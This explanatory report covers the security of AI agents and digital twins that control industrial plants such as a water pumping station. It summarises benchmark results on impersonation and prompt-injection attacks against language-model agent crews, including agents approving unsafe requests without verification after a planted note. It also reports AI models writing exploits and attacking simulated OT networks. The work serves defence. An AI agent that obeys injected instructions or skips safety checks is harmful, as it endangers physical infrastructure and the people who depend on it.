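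*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts a crew of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. The attacker, also a language model, can send up to ten messages per session. It can pose as a manager, an equipment supplier or an outside body such as a regulator, or it can speak through a compromised helper agent that the crew consults. High-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor. The attack succeeds if the simulated plant loses one of six critical safety functions, so nobody has to judge the conversation to determine the result.

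The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 12.1% (Gemma 4 26B) of the sessions ended in the loss of a safety function. No session succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one.

Recorded attacks probably understate the danger, because they cannot adjust to the crew's replies. In a larger run with attacks generated separately for each model, the success rate was 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The two runs used different sets of sessions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

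Adding a safety adviser, another agent running on the same model, had opposite effects on two of the models. With all the other guardrails on and the plant running normally, it reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but increased them on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. The Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed. These figures come from one configuration run with a single random seed, and all four models tested are small or fairly old. The plant is an abstract text simulation, so the experiment tests a crew's decisions and provides little evidence about reactor physics.

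In *SiLR* (2026), no attack on tool-using agents succeeded in 60 episodes, although with so few trials the true success rate could be as high as 6%. Some attacks impersonated an operator and demanded an aggressive setpoint, while others added a false statement that all readings were normal. Before allowing an action, a separate program recomputed the violations from the live simulator. The attacker could deceive the agent but could not alter the state that this program used, a protection that the twin in the grid experiment lacked.

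Qianxue Xia also tested agents on the grid, in 1,500 episodes with three recent Claude models. The agents could consult independent meters. When false data was the only attack, they caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests, while a simple program that relied on the twin's data carried out every one. The agents usually read the meters without being told to.

The researcher then added a note to the data saying that verification was not required. Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Opus 5.5 approved none. A check outside the agents would have blocked all three approvals. Because the agents were cautious, they carried out only 68% to 76% of the safe increases in export, while the simple program combined with the outside check carried out 96%.

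The robot experiment in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) covers less of the chain. It tests whether agents carry out injected actions in a simulator that does not model fire, injury or damage. It counts an executed command as a success even if the command would have done no harm in reality.

### The Idaho National Laboratory scenarios

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, has published some of the most detailed work on attacks against industrial digital twins. One of its reports describes a hypothetical explosion, but the measured results are much less dramatic.

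| Work | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered pressure sensors | Hypothetical | Early wear and an emergency shutdown |
| Stolen copy of a cloud twin | Hypothetical | Loss of cooling and an explosion |
| Jammed wireless sensors | Hypothetical | Manual operation and reduced output |
| Attacks on a twin's prediction models | Tested with a PLC and a reactor simulator | Much larger forecast errors |
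| Effect of those errors on the reactor | Inferred | Too much or too little water, probably followed by a shutdown |
| Twin of the MAGNET test facility | Tested without an attack | The twin adjusted the controls by itself |

*Attack Surface Analysis of the Digital Twin* (Spirito, Ly and Veretennikov, 2023) presents three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a spy takes a job at a sensor factory and installs malicious firmware. The sensors then report slightly false pressures, so the twin learns an incorrect baseline for normal operation. As a result, the twin runs the reactor beyond the limits of the reactor's components, which wear out early. When the pressure becomes critical, the sensors flood the network so that the twin cannot respond, and the operators shut the reactor down.

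In the second scenario, attackers exploit a flaw in a cloud service, copy the twin and rehearse on the copy. They find that false data can make the real twin reduce the power to the cooling systems, and the resulting explosion damages the reactor vessel. This can happen only if the twin controls both the main and backup power supplies and every other protection fails. Spirito and colleagues recommend analogue interlocks that need no external power, and an effective one would stop this sequence. The scenario helps identify such dependencies but is not evidence that a real plant has them.

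The third scenario has the mildest result. Attackers jam the wireless sensors from outside the fence, the twin stops receiving sensor data, and the operators take over by hand. The plant produces less electricity for a while but suffers no serious damage.

In *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) report tests on their testbed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which connected a simulator of a pressurised water reactor to a PLC and several machine-learning models. They ran 18 attacks, covering three attack types on three models, each built in two ways.

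In one attack, the intruder cracked a database password and replaced every training value for the water flow into a steam generator with the maximum. Retraining on this data hardly affected the models that detect malfunctions and classify the generator's state, but it made the forecasting models much less accurate. During changes in power, the average error of the manually tuned forecaster rose from 0.20 to 5.02. The error of the automatically tuned one rose from 0.014 to 7.18, and its forecast of the flow was 210 kilograms per second too high.

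A control system that acted on this forecast might supply too little water and let the steam generator dry out. The manually tuned model erred in the opposite direction, which might lead the system to supply too much. The tests showed neither result, because the researchers left out the model that selects control actions. The abstract of the journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, still lists that model as part of the design, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the attacks had reached the controls.

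Spirito and Lamb expect safety systems such as relief valves and water injection to compensate unless the attacker disables them too. A second steam generator could also help. They think the most plausible outcome is a shutdown followed by an investigation.

The MAGNET test shows that a twin can control equipment. In July 2022, the laboratory's twin of this non-nuclear facility predicted an undesirable state and adjusted the controls to return the facility to a steady state. No one has yet attacked a twin's models in an experiment and traced the effect to real equipment at a plant of this kind.

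### Spread between twins and from shared suppliers

One twin can pass an error to another that uses its output. For example, the treatment works upstream might have a twin that plans production from the pumping station's demand forecast. If an attacker raises that forecast from 10 to 12 million litres a day, the works plans to treat 20% too much water. An electricity supplier's twin might then predict a higher load from that plan. The three forecasts agree only because they repeat one error. A flow meter at the works would soon reveal the mistake, but a twin that receives only other twins' forecasts has no measurements to check them against.

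Errors can also spread through documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines attacks on language models that write new industrial documents from existing ones, whose content may influence later technical work. The assistant could copy a false bearing limit from a supplier's specification into a maintenance plan. If the station then indexes the plan, the next search finds both documents, and the plan appears to confirm the false limit.

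A shared supplier lets one attack affect many sites. The grid experiment gives a rough measure of the effect. The twin approved 95% of unsafe requests when the attacker controlled the data from all the solar installations, compared with 39% when the attacker controlled only the data of the group making the request, because uncompromised data from the other installations exposed many of the contradictions. Such a wide compromise is plausible, since Qianxue Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major suppliers.

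Spirito and colleagues warn about buying the twin and the physical control system from the same company. A single attack on that supplier could corrupt both the equipment and the model meant to detect problems with it. A backup site also offers less protection if it runs the same software and receives the same malicious update.

### The record of physical incidents

No publicly recorded attack on an AI component of a digital twin appears to have caused physical damage. The well-known cases are ordinary OT attacks. *PLCBench* cites Stuxnet, which sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran; BlackEnergy, malware associated with the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid; and Triton, which targeted a petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system. These attacks prove that software can cause or threaten physical harm, but the attackers did not need a twin's AI, and neither did the intruders who reached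 water utilities' PLCs directly in 2023.

Infections at nuclear plants are even weaker evidence. Spirito and Lamb mention spyware at Gundremmingen in Germany and Kudankulam in India, but neither infection directly compromised the core control systems.

OT incidents are common. A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that they had hit a third of industrial organisations and recorded its largest single-year jump in incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). These incidents need not involve a twin, AI or physical damage.

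Recent news about AI and PLCs is mostly about attackers using AI as a tool. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and other agencies about real attacks. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs used by water utilities.

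The consulting company Booz Allen let AI models attack industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Such an attack could also happen to a waterworks that has no digital twin and no AI of its own.

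The lack of recorded cases is only partly reassuring. Few twins with language-model agents are known to control working equipment, so there have been few opportunities for this kind of damage. Some cases could also go unrecognised. A bearing that fails after a false forecast looks like any other worn bearing, so an investigator who doesn't compare the forecast with the vibration readings would probably blame the bearing.

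## Defences for the whole architecture

Plain message formats, extra sensors, document filters and retrieval permissions each protect one part of a digital twin. The pumping station's staff cannot know which part an attacker will compromise first, so they also need controls that limit the damage whichever part fails.

The most directly relevant official advice is the joint guidance on AI in OT that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies advise owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. For owners who still choose AI, they recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI system never needs a standing connection into it. They recommend limiting AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. Logs should record each AI component's inputs and outputs under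 an identity that no person or ordinary program shares, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent or an operator changed a setpoint. Engineers should also define safe operating limits and decide in advance how poor the AI's output must get before the site returns to conventional automation or manual control.

The agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because AI may be unreliable and can invent facts. Their advice therefore applies even without an attack. By "safety" they mean physical safety, so a language model should not decide whether to stop the pumps at 7 bar. It is less clear whether proposing an outlet pressure counts as a safety decision, because 4.8 bar is harmless but 6.8 bar might burst a main. One reasonable answer is to let the model propose only values within a range that engineers have already found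 safe.

The guidance is voluntary. It includes no tests of how much its measures reduce attacks or damage, so evidence for individual measures has to come from other sources.

### The pumping station redrawn

In the original layout, the wear model's server was on level 3, next to the SCADA system. A safer layout divides the station into zones, each a group of equipment with similar security needs and a controlled boundary.

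| Zone | Equipment | Connections to other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety instrumented system, with its own pressure sensor and wiring to the pumps | None |
| Control | PLC, SCADA system, historian, command gate | Sends readings to the twin zone; receives proposed setpoints |
| Twin | Copy of the historian, wear model's server, the twin's screen | Receives readings; sends readings and estimates to the assistant |
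| Assistant | Language model's server, retrieval data store, chat page | Receives readings and estimates; sends proposed setpoints |

Readings leave the control zone through a data diode, a device with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Nothing can travel back through it, even if an attacker controls every computer on the receiving side. The receiver also cannot request lost readings, so the sender may have to transmit each reading several times.

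The wear estimates appear on a separate screen in the control room, because sending them to the SCADA screen would require a connection back into the control zone. However, an operator may neglect a second screen, and CISA would prefer information about the AI's performance to appear on the operators' existing screens.

Each program gets only the permissions it needs. The agent's account can add a proposed setpoint but cannot edit or accept one. The account that writes to the PLC can change only the outlet-pressure setpoint. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. It also advises against connecting the login systems of the office and control networks, so that a stolen office password cannot be used to log in to the SCADA system.

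### A command gate outside the model

The command gate is a small program in the control zone that checks every proposal against fixed rules. It contains no language model, so a planted document cannot persuade it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes such a gate on a real air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. Every command from the agent takes the same path:

1. The gate checks that the setting is on the list of those the agent may change.
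2. It checks that the new value is within the permitted range.
3. It checks whether a person has changed anything on the plant recently.
4. It checks the size of the change, the total change over an hour and over a longer period, and the time since the last change.
5. It writes the value, reads it back from the plant, and records the command. It records refused commands too.

At the pumping station, the rules for a proposed pressure *p* might be:

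4.6 ≤ p ≤ 5.6 bar

|p − current setpoint| ≤ 0.4 bar

sum of all changes in 24 hours ≤ 0.6 bar

The proposal to go from 5.2 to 4.8 bar passes all three rules. A proposal of 6.8 bar fails the first. The third rule stops an attacker from moving the pressure back and forth between 4.8 and 5.2 bar every hour. Each value is harmless by itself, but repeated swings can weaken old pipes.

The gate should check a proposal before the operator sees it and again just before writing it to the PLC. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a physics laboratory where the software stores approvals, which stay valid after somebody tightens the limits unless the operator cancels them by hand. At the station, without the second check, an approval given on Monday for 5.5 bar could take effect on Tuesday, after an engineer had lowered the limit to 5.4 bar.

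*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a gate's effect. A language model can choose new setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The gate copies the current state of a twin, simulates the proposed setpoints on the copy and checks nine limits. Without the gate, the model tended to abandon the product specification. Adding the gate reduced the 95th-percentile accumulated control error across the test cases from 11.5 to 0.77.

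The gate also interfered with good control. In a larger set of tests, 534 of its 590 interventions occurred where the operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, which made even a well-behaved operating point unusable. The pumping station would have this problem if its engineers set the upper limit at 5.2 bar, its normal pressure. Rosenthal still counts 318 actively harmful proposals that the gate corrected. These results come from a model that controls a column badly, so they do not show how the gate would perform against an attacker who had studied its rules.

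Fixed rules and simulation catch different mistakes. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), rule checks need little computation and are predictable, but they do not account for how the plant behaves over time. Simulation does, but it takes longer. Unlike with fixed rules, falsified data can also cause a simulation to pass an unsafe request, as happened in the grid experiment. A sensible gate would apply the fixed limits first and never let a favourable simulation override them.

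Similar gates protect laboratory equipment. *APEXA* (2026) runs five fixed checks before any motor command at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, and was evaluated with four language models. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) states that nobody has tested its safety layer against deliberate attacks. That layer protects the machine but has no model of the coating process, so it could allow a safe recipe that doesn't produce a useful coating.

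### Three failures

Suppose an attacker takes over the language model's server, a contractor plants a work order, or somebody falsifies the wear forecast.

| Control | Server takeover | Planted work order | False forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Blocks any return through the readings link | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow credentials | The attacker can add proposals but not accept them | The agent can add proposals but not accept them | No effect |
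| Command gate | Refuses 6.8 bar but allows 5.6 | Refuses 6.8 bar but allows 5.6 | No effect, as there is no command |
| Operator's approval | May catch a bad proposal within the limits | May catch a bad proposal within the limits | A planner may question the estimate |
| Logs | Help to trace the proposals | Help to find the document | Help to date the change |
| Alarms and control without AI | The pumps keep running | A fixed alarm can contradict the assistant | A fixed alarm can contradict the forecast |

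The attacker on the language model's server can still steal the retrieved documents and give operators false advice. They can also send a malformed proposal to try to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, so this program should accept only very simple messages, such as one number and a time.

A larger gap remains in the twin zone, where an attacker could still falsify the estimated pressure on the hill. If the operator responded by typing 6.2 bar into the SCADA system, the gate would not stop her because it checks only the agent's proposals. The engineers could build the same upper limit into the PLC, where it would apply to people too, but they would then need a documented way to override it in an emergency. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" in OT because strict access rules must not endanger people or equipment.

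The effect of the planted work order depends on its contents. If it contains an instruction to propose 6.8 bar, the gate rejects the proposal and records the attempt. Staff should investigate that rejection, since an agent that has not been manipulated is unlikely to propose 6.8 bar. If the work order instead gives a false bearing limit of 7.5 millimetres per second, the agent may propose nothing and report to the operator that pump 2 is fine, which leaves the gate with nothing to check. A fixed alarm in the SCADA system, set at the manual's true limit of 5.5 millimetres per second, would still sound.

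The false forecast gets past nearly every barrier because it travels along a permitted route. CISA recommends statistical checks for implausible maintenance predictions. At the station, the estimate of a bearing's remaining life, *L*, should fall by about one day per day. The unexpected change is:

uₜ = Lₜ − (Lₜ₋₁ − 1)

If yesterday's estimate was 18 days, today's should be 17. An estimate of 200 is therefore an unexpected change of 183 days, which any sensible threshold would flag. A patient attacker could instead keep the estimate at 18 every day, so that the unexpected change is only one day at a time, but a running total would reach ten days after ten days. Lowering the pump's pressure can also lengthen the estimate, so someone would have to investigate before calling a longer estimate an attack.

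The fixed vibration alarm helps only if the vibration reading is genuine. Otherwise the station depends on routine inspections.

In all three cases, the station can disconnect the AI and keep supplying water. The PLC holds the last accepted pressure without the twin, and the maintenance team can return to inspecting bearings on a fixed schedule. This works only if staff still know how to do the work without the AI. CISA warns that operators may lose manual skills if they rely on AI, and suggests training them to check its output by other means, including their own senses. The station could turn the assistant off for one shift a month to find out what no longer works without it.

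### Twins that must send commands

A data diode suits a twin that only monitors the equipment. If the twin must also change the equipment, information has to travel in the opposite direction too, and the station has three main ways to arrange this.

The safest option is to have an operator read the proposed pressure from the twin's screen and type it into the SCADA system, so that no electronic path leads back into the control zone. This is practical for two changes a day but not for the distillation column, where a new setpoint every five minutes would mean typing 288 a day. The operator can also mistype the number, so the SCADA system should apply the gate's limits to the typed value.

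A second option is a separate inbound channel that carries only proposals, as in the redrawn station. Even if this channel uses a second diode, the two diodes together form a two-way connection, so an attacker could send messages in through one and watch their effect through the other. The protection then depends on the program that reads the proposals and on the gate behind it. This is weaker than having no inbound path but much better than an ordinary network connection, through which an attacker could try to log in or reach other services.

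The third is to run the controlling model inside the control zone, where it can send commands without crossing the boundary. This might suit a small prediction model. It would work badly for the station's assistant, because the contractors' documents would also have to enter the control zone. Any flaw in the inference server would also be much closer to the PLC.

CISA describes OT networks as primarily one-way, with as few inbound connections as possible, which allows the second option. CISA does not quantify how much safety a site loses by adding one inbound path.

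### When approval becomes routine

The operator is supposed to reject any bad proposal that the gate allows, but may not do so reliably. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests it shows them. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not prove that people approve them carelessly.

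In a more informative test that Anthropic ran, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to argue for fewer manual approvals in its own product. Programmers clicking through commands also differ from an operator who sees two proposals a day and knows the town. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test in a control room.

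If the station's operator did no better than the testers, a bad proposal within the gate's limits would have an 86% chance of approval. A persistent attacker would still run a risk. If her decisions were independent, the chance that she rejected at least one of ten bad proposals would be:

1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 77%

That matters only if a rejection leads someone to investigate, and by then she would probably have accepted several others.

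Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and suggests that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. The station could therefore present fewer proposals and show more context with each, such as the lowest pressure expected on the hill, the documents it is based on, and the reading from an independent sensor. The engineers could also occasionally insert a harmless but wrong proposal, which the software would never carry out, to measure how often operators notice.

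### Why OT patches arrive slowly

With local hosting, the station's own staff have to update the inference servers, the vector database and everything else that runs beside them. They might install an update overnight in an office, but in OT it may have to wait for months.

CISA gives several reasons why operational technology (OT) is hard to scan and update. Much of this equipment runs continuously, so an update may require a planned shutdown. It also stays in service for decades, and the maker of an old device may no longer provide updates. An ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline. Before a change, engineers should review its effects on safety, operations and maintenance, and they should back up the whole system before and after. A separate test system would reduce the risk of a bad update, but many sites cannot afford one.

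If the station installs updates only at shutdowns 26 weeks apart, and fixes come out at random times, the average delay in installing a fix is 13 weeks. A monthly maintenance window would reduce this to about two weeks.

Because the redrawn station's pumps run without the AI, staff can take down an inference server to update it on any weekday, and update the PLC at the next shutdown. If the wear model ran inside the control zone and adjusted the pumps directly, staff would probably have to leave its server until a shutdown too. A working fallback therefore also makes it easier to install updates.

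When an update has to wait, CISA recommends isolating the vulnerable system, monitoring it more closely, or blocking known attacks at a network device in front of it. Equipment at the edge of the network needs faster updates than the rest because it enforces the network's boundaries. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* also treats edge devices as more urgent than a PLC deep inside a plant. Nozomi sells OT security products, but the advice is sound as long as the boundaries hold, since an intruder who gets past them will find the oldest flaws on the most important machines.

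### What AI-assisted discovery changes

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, over 99% of which had no fix yet.

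For OT, their results on known flaws matter more. The model wrote working attacks without human help, given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One attack on the Linux operating system took it under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to write an attack almost immediately, while a site that updates every 26 weeks stays exposed for about as long as before.

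Finding flaws has also become faster than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high-severity or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 of them (14%) had a fix (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). This count came early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, so more fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A fix took two weeks on average, and the station waits another 13 weeks on average to install it, so most of the 15 weeks from report to installation is the station's own delay.

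Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos against the public evidence. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing attacks (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because the number found also rose with the money spent on looking. In the heavily checked code of curl, a program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, released in June, to be modestly better. It concludes that wide access to such models would require much faster patching.

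Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The dispute makes little difference to the pumping station, because if older models can find the same flaws, attackers have had the ability for longer. Epoch AI's review supports the claim that attacks can be written faster, which is the greater problem for a site that installs known fixes late.

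The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether such models can carry out a whole attack on an industrial system. Its simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it, so the result is little evidence of what would happen at a station with working barriers.

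Real OT may also be harder to study than ordinary software. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* points out that researchers often need the physical device and must understand how it affects the machinery. The station's inference servers lack this protection. Many run open-source code on ordinary computers, so anyone can examine them with the same tools.

Defenders can use the models too. *Refuted by Default* describes how the OT security company Dragos ran Mythos Preview on its own products. One part of the work produced 313 reports of possible flaws, 86 of which were confirmed by a working attack. Dragos says it fixed all the vulnerabilities it identified through its normal update cycle, but a waterworks is protected only once it installs the fixes. In another part, the AI read the code and rated eight of ten possible attack chains as critical, but only two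 kept that rating after tests on a running system. A waterworks that shut down its pumps for every critical rating would therefore cause a lot of disruption for little benefit.

### Standards and binding rules

IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial security, requires an owner to divide a site into zones and control the connections between them, called conduits. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and chooses one of four security levels for it. The lowest protects against accidental misuse and the highest against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Other parts cover suppliers' development processes and update management.

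Zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. A computer gets no special trust for being on the right network, and each request for access must be justified by who is asking, what they want and how risky it is. CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply the office version of zero trust wholesale to OT. For example, strict encryption can delay time-sensitive messages, and an expired certificate could stop an encrypted connection. Signing the messages and leaving their contents readable is usually safer.

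Zero trust and IEC 62443 are compatible. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that the ISA, the professional body behind the industrial standards, published a paper in August 2024 on reaching zero-trust goals with IEC 62443. At the pumping station, the engineers would apply IEC 62443 by separating the assistant from the control zone, and zero trust by verifying each proposal that crosses the boundary, even though it comes from their own software.

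Standards for AI security cover the models and their data. CISA lists three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. But CISA finds that current international AI standards are mostly written for ordinary IT, rather than for a model whose output can change the pressure in a water main. An owner therefore has to combine them with the industrial standards.

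| Document | Main subject | Binding on the pumping station? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Zones, connections and security processes | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it |
| CISA's zero-trust guide | Identity, access, monitoring and recovery in OT | No |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Oversight, data flows and fallback | No |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Only if a law, regulator or contract requires it |

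Binding rules depend on the country and the industry. Companies that run North America's bulk electricity grid must follow cybersecurity standards. The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires human oversight and cybersecurity for AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The station's assistant might fall outside that category if it only explains manuals, but this is harder to judge once it can propose a pressure.

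An owner can also bind a supplier to some of the advice by writing it into the contract. CISA suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and requiring the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The contract should also let the operator turn off the AI features. A small waterworks may have little bargaining power with a large supplier, so it should ask before it buys.
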